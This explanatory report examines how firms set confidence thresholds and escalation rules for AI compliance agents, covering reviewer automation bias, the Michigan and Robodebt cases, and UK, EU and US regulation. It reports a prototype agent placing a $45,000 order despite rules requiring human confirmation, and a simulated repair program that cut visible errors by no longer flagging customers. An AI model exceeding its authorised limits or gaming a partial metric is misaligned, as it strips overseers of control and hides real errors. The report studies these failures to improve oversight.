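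The missed order is hard to excuse because two rules covered it. Besides the $10,000 limit, a general rule required a person to confirm every irreversible action and named purchase orders as an example. Bandara and colleagues write that in both of its errors the model consulted the right rules but reasoned from them to the wrong conclusion. Comparing the order's $45,000 with the $10,000 limit takes no judgement, so code in the purchasing system could have stopped the order every time. The researchers recommend adding fixed enforcement where a firm needs certainty.

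The general rule, read literally, also makes the $10,000 limit pointless, because a person would have to confirm every order, however small. A firm that escalates every irreversible action may overwhelm its reviewers, since many routine actions, such as sending a notice to a client, can't be undone.

### Hard triggers beside the score

A hard trigger is a condition that sends a case to a person whatever the model's score. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing wireless networks that combines a hard trigger with a score threshold. The system escalates a diagnosis if the score is too low, or if most of the repeated runs reached a different diagnosis, even when the score is high.

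Triggers work best when they test conditions that the model's output can't change, such as an order's value, a missing document or an expired version of a rule. A trigger based on the model's uncertainty is less reliable, because the model itself has to detect that uncertainty. Sarkar's rule against uncited answers was a hard trigger, but the model could satisfy it with any citation.

Missing evidence is probably the most useful trigger for escalation at a compliance desk. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated 23,000 credit cases in which databases sometimes failed to respond. In about 16% of the cases, the missing response made a sound decision impossible, so the right action was to escalate. A pipeline that didn't check for missing responses decided 55% of these cases anyway. Adding a checking layer reduced this to 6.5%, but Akhtyamov assumed how often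 the layer would catch and correct a mistake, so the improvement doesn't show how well a real checker would perform. A firm can do better than a checker that guesses by recording which databases responded and using code to escalate every case with a missing response.

### Thresholds by consequence

When no trigger catches a case, none of the four prototypes follows the basic cost rule of requiring more confidence where an error would do more harm. Atri applies one error limit to every rule, and the Canadian agent uses a threshold of 0.80 for everything from a trade agreement to a city's planning by-law. Bandara and colleagues distinguish actions by value and reversibility, but their prototype has no confidence score, so they can't let the agent act on a large order when it is nearly certain.

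The threshold can be lower when the firm catches and reverses errors, because each error then costs less on average. In the $3,000 example, with perfect reviewers at $60 a case, the threshold was 0.98. Suppose the firm can cancel a wrong action for $100 if someone notices it within a day, which happens 80% of the time. The average cost of an error is then 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $680, and the threshold falls to about 0.91. If nobody checks, no errors are cancelled and the threshold should stay at 0.98.

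A firm can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If the agent finishes a disclosure notice on Monday morning that is due Tuesday, the firm can hold it until Monday evening so that staff have time to cancel it. This doesn't work for a payment that must be sent within seconds.

### Missing scores

A model sometimes returns a garbled reply or a refusal instead of a confidence score. This happened in eight of 12,000 runs in the clinical test by Chatrath and colleagues. They set the missing scores to zero, so those cases went to people first.

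The same fix would go wrong in other designs. In Atri's system, a score of zero would probably fall in the automatic noncompliant band, so nobody would review the case. On the Canadian agent's scale, zero means a grave violation. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault store an empty value instead, which they counted as flagged in their evaluation. But the running agent acts on scores "at or below" 0.80, and an empty value can't be compared with that threshold. The safest design uses a separate rule to send cases with missing scores to a reviewer and never converts those scores to numbers.

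### Logs and retesting

To investigate a wrong decision, a firm needs to know the score, the threshold, the trigger that fired, and the versions of the rule and the model. Sarkar's system records every step and every intervention in an append-only log. The Canadian agent prints a record of each escalation but doesn't save it, so nothing remains for an auditor. Akhtyamov's system writes each record before a change takes effect. Each record includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes any later deletion.

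In the supermarket test, the agent's written reasoning was complete in all 40 runs, including the two in which the agent was wrong, so a complete log doesn't mean that the decisions were sound.

Logs also help a firm decide what to retest. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three situations. If only the target or the price of review changes, the firm can recalculate the threshold from old results. If the definition of a right answer changes, it can regrade old results, provided the records contain enough detail. If the model, its tools or the mix of cases changes, it has to run the cases again. Rerunning the cases is easy to skip. When a supplier withdrew the model that the Canadian agent used early in its development, the developers switched to another by changing one setting. A firm that made such a switch could keep using a threshold fitted to the old model without noticing.

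When a rule changes, the labels on past cases may be wrong. Akhtyamov simulated an agent that screens customers, without using a language model, and changed the interpretation of its rule so that the agent flagged too many customers. A program then proposed repairs, which were accepted only if they passed a test on past cases. With the old labels, all 8,490 proposals failed, including the exactly correct repair, which was proposed 470 times. After Akhtyamov relabelled the past cases under the new interpretation, 144 of 7,449 proposals passed, and none of those made the agent worse on a second set of past cases.

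Akhtyamov also tried accepting any repair that reduced visible errors in recent work. Reviewers checked every customer the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging customers. The program accepted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs the final agent missed more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. In one set-up it missed 80% on average, even though its false-alarm rate was as low as a correctly repaired agent's. A firm that lowers its threshold whenever reviewers complain about needless escalations could make the same mistake.

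## What happens after a case reaches a person

Escalation makes a decision safer only if reviewers correct more of the agent's mistakes than they add of their own. Testing this requires comparing the results of people alone, an AI system alone, and people who see the system's answers, all on the same cases. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with law students and debt cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.

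### A test with debt cases

When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have an average of four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect such as an expired time limit should have prevented judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had major defects.

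The researchers then built an AI system that assesses each requirement and quotes the documents it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the system. The students had ten minutes for each case.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI system alone | Students with AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
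| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The AI system made the students 5.3 points more accurate and 26% faster. But for a firm that already has an agent, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, because the firm is choosing between letting the agent act and paying someone to check it. Adding students to the AI system raised average accuracy by only about one point, which could be due to chance. On the last requirement, adding them lowered accuracy by two points.

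Even a one-point improvement can be worth paying for. Over seven requirements, it prevents about seven errors per 100 cases. If each error cost $3,000, review would save $210 a case and cost $60. However, the students reviewed every case, while a compliance reviewer mostly gets the ones that were hard for the agent.

Students corrected most of the AI system's mistakes, but they also accepted some mistakes in cases that students without the system had judged correctly. With or without the system, students spotted only three of the six cases with a defective chain of ownership.

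### Errors that come with high confidence

Reviewers can correct only the errors that reach them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) measured how often AI systems give wrong answers with high confidence. Early in 2026, the researchers gave the consumer versions of three systems 60 disputes about Indian contract law. Each system had to give a definite verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The researchers counted wrong verdicts rated 9 or higher as high-confidence errors.

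| System | Right | Wrong | High-confidence errors | Share of all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

All 19 of Meta AI's errors were high-confidence. A firm that escalated only answers with a confidence below 9 would have missed all of them, along with three of ChatGPT's seven errors and five of Perplexity's 14.

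The systems did worst on ten cases about specific relief, most of which depended on a 2018 amendment. ChatGPT got seven of these right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. In one case, Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period when the amended Act required 30 days' written notice. In another, Meta AI gave a confidence of 10 to an answer that overlooked the Supreme Court's recall of an earlier ruling. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments may outweigh the new law in a model's output, though they could not look inside the systems to check. Their prompt may have raised the scores, because it told each system to answer as a senior judge and did not let it abstain.

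The paper's title also raises the question of whether students know when legal AI is wrong, but the survey of 380 Indian law students didn't test this, because it gave them no AI answers to check. In the survey, 79% said they had come across an invented citation, and 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had seen invented citations several times rated how often they checked AI answers at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. This difference may be because bad experiences make students more careful, but students who check more citations will also find more invented ones.

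When an agent is confident but wrong, its answer usually skips review. If a spot check or a hard trigger sends the answer to a person anyway, the reviewer may see a high confidence score beside it, which can make the error harder to catch.

### What the score does to the reviewer

People tend to take on some of an AI system's confidence. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured participants' confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI system was very certain and 5.6 when it was not, but it barely differed between right (5.8) and wrong (5.7) advice. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence moved towards the AI system's over a series of joint decisions and stayed closer to it when they later decided alone. Immediate feedback on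 their results weakened the effect.

A low confidence score can make reviewers more careful. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, clinicians agreed less with the AI system and took longer to diagnose when its confidence was low. But more careful reviewers aren't necessarily more accurate. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites earlier research that found no evidence that showing confidence scores improved the accuracy of AI-assisted predictions.

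A firm can therefore use the score to route cases without showing it to the reviewer. Hiding the score matters most in spot checks of cases the agent decided alone, since all of those have high scores.

### How readily people defer

Estimates of deference depend heavily on who takes part in the study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy items, an estimated 8% of the cadets followed it, compared with 18% of the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) similarly found that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, was much weaker or absent in experiments where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find the bias used online workers,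 who earn more by finishing quickly.

Field evidence on whether officials defer too readily to computer advice is also fairly reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, found no sign that they use the scores as a shortcut. The first field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on the main outcomes, so judges may also have ignored useful advice. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a better result from a randomised trial in child protection, with a sample of 4,681. When workers could see a risk score while deciding which reports to investigate, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without simply following the score.

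Even an independent reviewer can miss an error with no outward sign. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent. Some of its programs were correct, some failed a visible check, and some had a hidden defect but passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. A compliance agent's misreading of "material" is like a hidden defect, since the resulting notice or closed file looks the same as a correct one.

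### When most alerts are false

Reviewers do worse when real violations are rare. In money-laundering checks, people review every alert. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of these alerts are false alarms. At that rate, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 95% of the time but miss every real violation.

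People drift towards that behaviour without meaning to. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless ones. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. If 50 of 1,000 alerts were real violations and reviewers missed half of them, 25 violations would pass with a person's approval. In the experiment, a majority vote of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than a single student did, because voting increases errors when the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

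The researchers then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Participants sorted images of cells, 20% of which were cancerous, mixed with other images on which they received immediate feedback. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, they missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced the misses but increased false alarms.

Another remedy kept false alarms low. Participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average, which tended to be too low. This method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Few firms could afford nine reviewers for each case, but any firm can mix old violations into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. It is unknown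 whether this works as well for legal questions as for images.

The number of alerts also matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 computer alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than those who got fewer than ten. In 30 of 48 studies reviewed in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, alerts had mainly negative effects, and some staff switched them off.

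False alarms can cancel the benefit of a sensitive detector. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* tested two systems that point out growths during bowel examinations in about 3,000 patients. Both systems detected every growth, but only the one with fewer false alarms helped doctors find significantly more. A firm that escalates more cases to be safe may likewise catch fewer violations. Escalating more cases also changes the reviewers' error rate, and therefore the threshold that the cost rule recommends.

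### How often legal experts agree

Even an alert and independent reviewer may give an answer that a colleague would reject. Agreement is high when the question is mostly factual. Before Worledge and colleagues ran their experiment, trained law students labeled the debt cases for them, and pairs of students agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement.

Agreement falls as questions require more judgement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated each document for compliance with the EU AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two specialists in French civil law looked for passages in court decisions that apply a legal provision without citing it. They agreed 67% of the time (a kappa of 0.33), and most disputes were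 over whether a passage stated a fact or applied the law. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), legal annotators judging whether a rewritten sentence kept its legal meaning agreed only 26% of the time (an alpha of 0.10).

These figures may not be typical, because many studies of legal text use a single annotator or don't report agreement between annotators, as *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes.

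Judges vary too. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) re-examined a 2024 experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided which state's law governed damages after a car accident. Kansas law capped the victim's award at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000. Some judges had to follow a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. Others had to apply a standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived.

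Overall, the judges gave the expected answer 52% of the time. Averaged over the versions of the case, the figure was 77% under the rule and 45% under the standard. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs.

GPT-5 wouldn't necessarily be the better reviewer. The standard leaves room for discretion, and many judges may have used that discretion to avoid a cap they considered unjust. When the standard pointed to the capped award, only 18% to 33% of judges applied the cap, depending on which party the case file portrayed more sympathetically. Similarly, a compliance reviewer may overrule the agent because they found a mistake or because they have a different view of what is fair. The firm needs to know the reviewer's reason, because the agent needs correcting only if it made a mistake.

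### Michigan's fraud findings

Two government systems show what can happen when reviewers inherit a mistaken method. Neither used a language model.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer program to identify fraud in unemployment claims and impose penalties. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

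| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A figure of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covers only the cases that the state had reviewed by then.

Findings that went to an investigator held up much better, but the state still reversed 44% of them. The comparison can't show how much the investigators helped, because the state did not assign cases to them at random. They may have received cases in which fraud was more likely.

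*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, states that the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and treated the result as evidence of work in weeks when the person claimed benefits. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who accepted the method could read the file carefully and still confirm the program's mistake.

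The final review also found that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive takes more judgement than working out whether they were overpaid, which is largely arithmetic.

### Robodebt and the lost legal advice

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a similar shortcut. It averaged a person's income over a longer period to find supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to the broadcaster SBS. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

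The Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that lawyers advised the Department of Social Services in November 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, received this advice at the time. In January 2015 the human services minister was briefed that the law might have to change, but the scheme went ahead.

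Doubts about robodebt came up again once it was running. In January 2017 a lawyer at the Department of Human Services told a colleague that the legal arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). The department later received advice that averaging was unlawful, in connection with a court case brought by a woman named Masterton. One official told the commission he thought this advice applied only to her case, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

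People escalated the right question about Robodebt more than once, but the answers did not stop the scheme. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals state what legal advice officials have received, who gave it, and whether the government's own solicitor agrees with it. A compliance firm can apply the same idea by assigning each doubt about how to read a rule to a named person with a deadline, and by suspending every action that depends on that reading if the person doesn't answer in time.

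### What to put in front of the reviewer

A good escalation message tells the reviewer what kind of help the agent needs. For the conflict case, it could look like this:

| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The notice is due by the end of Tuesday |
| Disputed word | "Material", in the rule on conflicts of interest |
| First reading | A brother's job at the fund company is enough, so the firm must send the notice |
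| Second reading | The brother must also gain from the sale, so the duty depends on how he is paid |
| Missing fact | Whether the brother earns commission on the bond fund |
| Already checked | The rule covers this firm and this adviser, with links to the passages |
| Hidden at first | The agent's own answer and its confidence |

The missing fact may settle the matter. If the brother earns commission, both readings require the notice, and the reviewer doesn't have to choose between them.

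There is good evidence for linking each point to its source. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, quotations helped students most when they would otherwise have had to search many pages. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%, and students checked it 30% faster. Evidence for individual claims also helped in a small trial described in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), in which 14 analysts at two securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Those who received evidence reports detected 28 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43% faster, with no significant rise in false alarms. In interviews afterwards, nearly all of these analysts called the reports useful, and the claim-by-claim detail emerged as the most helpful feature.

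Longer explanations are harder to justify. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Showing the competing readings of a disputed word may work better, because the reviewer then chooses between readings instead of approving a conclusion, but none of these experiments tested that.

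Hiding the agent's answer at first lets the reviewer form an independent view, but the reviewer may still use good advice poorly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37% of difficult questions right on their own and 50% right after seeing an AI system's answers, although the researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment doesn't show whether this order works better than showing the AI answer immediately.

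The reviewer's first answer, given before seeing the agent's, is useful to the firm even if the reviewer later changes it. If reviewers often reach the agent's answer on their own, their agreement is evidence that the answer is sound. The firm should check whether the agent was right in cases where reviewers switched to its answer after seeing it, if this happens often.

Approving the agent's answer should take a reviewer as much work as rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve an answer with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for either choice and auditing a sample of the cases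 in which the reviewer agreed with the machine.

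## What regulators require and what firms report

None of the laws, guidance and official statements discussed below sets a confidence threshold, such as 95%, above which an agent may act alone. They make someone responsible for the agent, and some require a person to be involved in certain decisions, but the firm has to choose the threshold and defend it.

### Responsibility without a number in the UK

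The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they build or buy an AI system. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. Albu does not list a confidence level among the FCA's expectations.

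According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's advice to consumers describes several ways to authorise an agent, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent work within preset limits. These limits apply however confident the agent is, as does the $10,000 limit on orders in the supermarket prototype.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes a named senior manager responsible for each key area of a firm and requires that manager to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. FCA executive Jessica Rusu said in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA will use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing that involves AI agents. If a compliance agent failed to send conflict notices for a year, the FCA could ask the responsible manager why the threshold was 0.93 and not 0.98.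 A good answer would include the estimated costs of an error and a review, a calibration test, and regular checks of cases the agent had closed. A supplier's assurance that the score is reliable would not be enough.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, examines how well the regulatory regime works as AI agents do more. It describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the person's role. The examples in the table are illustrations and don't describe systems in use.

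| Person's role | Example from money-laundering and customer checks | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | An analyst asks the AI system to summarise a customer's file | Works effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | An investigator and the system build a case file together | Works effectively |
| 3. Consultant | The system sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate | Works, but people may need to challenge the output |
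| 4. Approver | The system investigates and drafts a report of suspicious activity, and an analyst approves the filing | Oversight becomes harder |
| 5. Observer | The system pursues investigations and adapts how it detects crime, while people monitor it | Human control is hard to demonstrate |

An agent with a confidence threshold works at level 5 for the cases it decides alone and at level 3 or 4 for the ones it escalates. Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.93 therefore moves some cases to level 5, where a senior manager will find it hardest to show that anyone was in control.

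Mills considers the existing framework sound, and Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) notes that there will be no separate AI rulebook. Instead, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October, a collection of examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. The collection is meant to help firms apply existing rules, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

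Banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. Slides in the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) explain that the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 gives principles for managing all types of models. In October 2025, the PRA discussed with 21 firms how to apply these principles to AI, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The consultancy Jaywing writes in *The PRA's AI roundtable* that firms struggle to set a "quantitative model risk appetite", a figure for how much model risk they will accept. For a compliance agent, this could be a 2% limit on wrong automatic decisions. The bank has to set this figure itself, and its supervisor may well ask to see it.

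Regulators have good reasons not to set a confidence threshold themselves. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be, so any single official figure would be too strict for some actions and too lax for others. Models also calculate confidence in different ways, so two firms could meet the same figure with agents of very different accuracy. "Every application requires a different approach," Rusu said in The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*. But without an official figure, a firm can't know beforehand whether its regulator will consider its threshold strict enough.

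### The EU, the United States and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but even this rule sets no confidence level. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare.

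Many compliance agents fall outside these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether individuals are creditworthy but excludes detecting financial fraud. The rules for these high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a firm should check which date now applies to its system.

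In 2011, US bank regulators issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk. They asked banks to have models challenged by informed people with enough independence and influence to get the models changed, and they let each bank decide what error rate to tolerate. In 2024, FINRA reminded securities brokers that its rules are technologically neutral, so a broker's duty to supervise its business still applies when it uses generative AI.

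In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which a financial institution would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, and then choose controls to match. Like the cost rule, the proposal calls for more caution when the potential harm is greater, but it doesn't express that caution as a number.

The Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that differences between the UK's approach, SR 11-7 and the EU AI Act raised their costs and kept them from using the same AI systems across borders (Bank of England, 2026).

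### When a high score isn't enough

Data protection law restricts some automated decisions, such as closing a customer's account, however confident the system is. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm relying on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

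The GDPR can therefore require a person to decide cases that a firm would automate based on cost. In the earlier payment example, the agent needed less confidence to block a payment than to clear one, because a missed violation cost the firm much more. But refusals are usually the greater danger for customers. Clearing an alert rarely harms the customer, while closing an account can leave someone unable to pay rent. A firm that considers only its own costs will let the agent refuse with less confidence than it needs to approve, even though the law is more likely to require a person for refusals.

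Adding a reviewer at the end may not avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if lenders draw strongly on that score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an agent's score might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the restriction for most kinds of data but keeps the right to human intervention. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a reviewer who approves everything with one click gives the firm little protection.

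### Must a person decide each case?

People disagree about how much a firm should rely on a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision before it takes effect. One view is that a person should decide every case with serious consequences, because a customer can explain unusual circumstances to that person and ask for reasons, and the person can stop a harmful action before it happens. Mills sees a role for human reviewers, writing that they can add judgement and accountability and that high-value or material actions need stronger controls. He expects cases such as complex complaints and suspected fraud to need human approval, review or escalation.

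The other view is that retaining overall accountability for the system matters more. Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, suggested this in May 2026, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Several participants in the Bank's discussions with firms similarly wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

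The AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts convened by the Bank and the FCA, has moved in the same direction. In February 2026, members said that keeping a human in the loop could become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In June they said it "may not be practical in all contexts", according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that meeting. They suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected data to see how its system responds. These are the members' views and don't commit either regulator. Many members work for firms that would save money if fewer cases needed a person.

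Suppose an agent closes 90,000 money-laundering alerts a year and gets 90 of them (0.1%) wrong. Having a person review every alert for ten minutes would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time staff. Checking a random sample of 3,000 would take 500 hours and find about three of the errors. That would be enough to show that errors are rare, but the other 87 would remain uncorrected. Reviewing every alert could in principle correct all 90, but the evidence on reviewers suggests that they would miss many.

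Overall accountability therefore works best where a firm can tolerate a few errors. It is a poor substitute for a decision by a person when one error can do someone serious and lasting harm. It also depends on someone measuring the results, because otherwise a manager is accountable for errors that nobody has counted. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 94% of firms that answered the detailed questions had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

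Mills takes a position between the two. He writes that firms that say a person remains "in the loop" also have to specify what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how the firm records any challenge, and how escalation works. A firm could meet these demands whether the person approves each case or supervises thousands.

### A complaint about unclear expectations

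In its response *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), UK Finance, a trade body with about 300 member firms, describes regulators' expectations about the human in the loop as "unclear". Members didn't know how much oversight to maintain, or how and when to apply it. They pointed out that the EU AI Act and the GDPR contain requirements for human involvement, while the purpose of an agent is to act without it. UK Finance suggested that people supervise according to risk and look at outputs and outcomes, since monitoring every step may be extremely difficult.

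In the same response, UK Finance cautioned regulators against issuing "premature" guidance. A detailed rule written now might require a person at steps where people turn out to be of little use, and firms would have to keep paying those people. UK Finance asked instead for discussions with regulators about particular uses. Most participants in the Bank's discussions also saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, though some wanted supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice.

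The FCA's October examples met that request, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Firms that prefer principles to rules have to accept some of this uncertainty. If the FCA published a required level of review, it would end the uncertainty but also remove the freedom that UK Finance wants to keep.

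### What firms say their agents do

The survey by the Bank and the FCA gives the broadest picture of agents in UK finance. The regulators received answers from 196 firms, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

| How firms use agents | Share |
|---|---|
| To support a person's decision | 80% |
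| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| To act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| To start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. Firms were also cautious about using agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. No more than 9% did so or expected to within a year, compared with 34% for automated messages to customers.

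CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That would be about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the UK survey. The surveys covered different firms, but much of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that closes an alert whenever five fixed conditions hold is autonomous in that nobody approves the closure, but it isn't "broadly autonomous" as the UK regulators used the term. UK Finance also complains that the industry has no agreed definition of an agent. A claim that a firm uses autonomous agents therefore means little unless it specifies what the agents may do without a person's approval.

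Some firms use AI mainly to check more cases and leave the decisions to people. The insurance broker Reassured uses it to audit all of its two million monthly calls and flag problems for human review, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. It previously audited 12%. If the system flagged even 1% of calls, people would have to review 20,000 a month. At five minutes each, that would occupy about ten full-time staff. The coverage figures don't measure how many problems the system misses.

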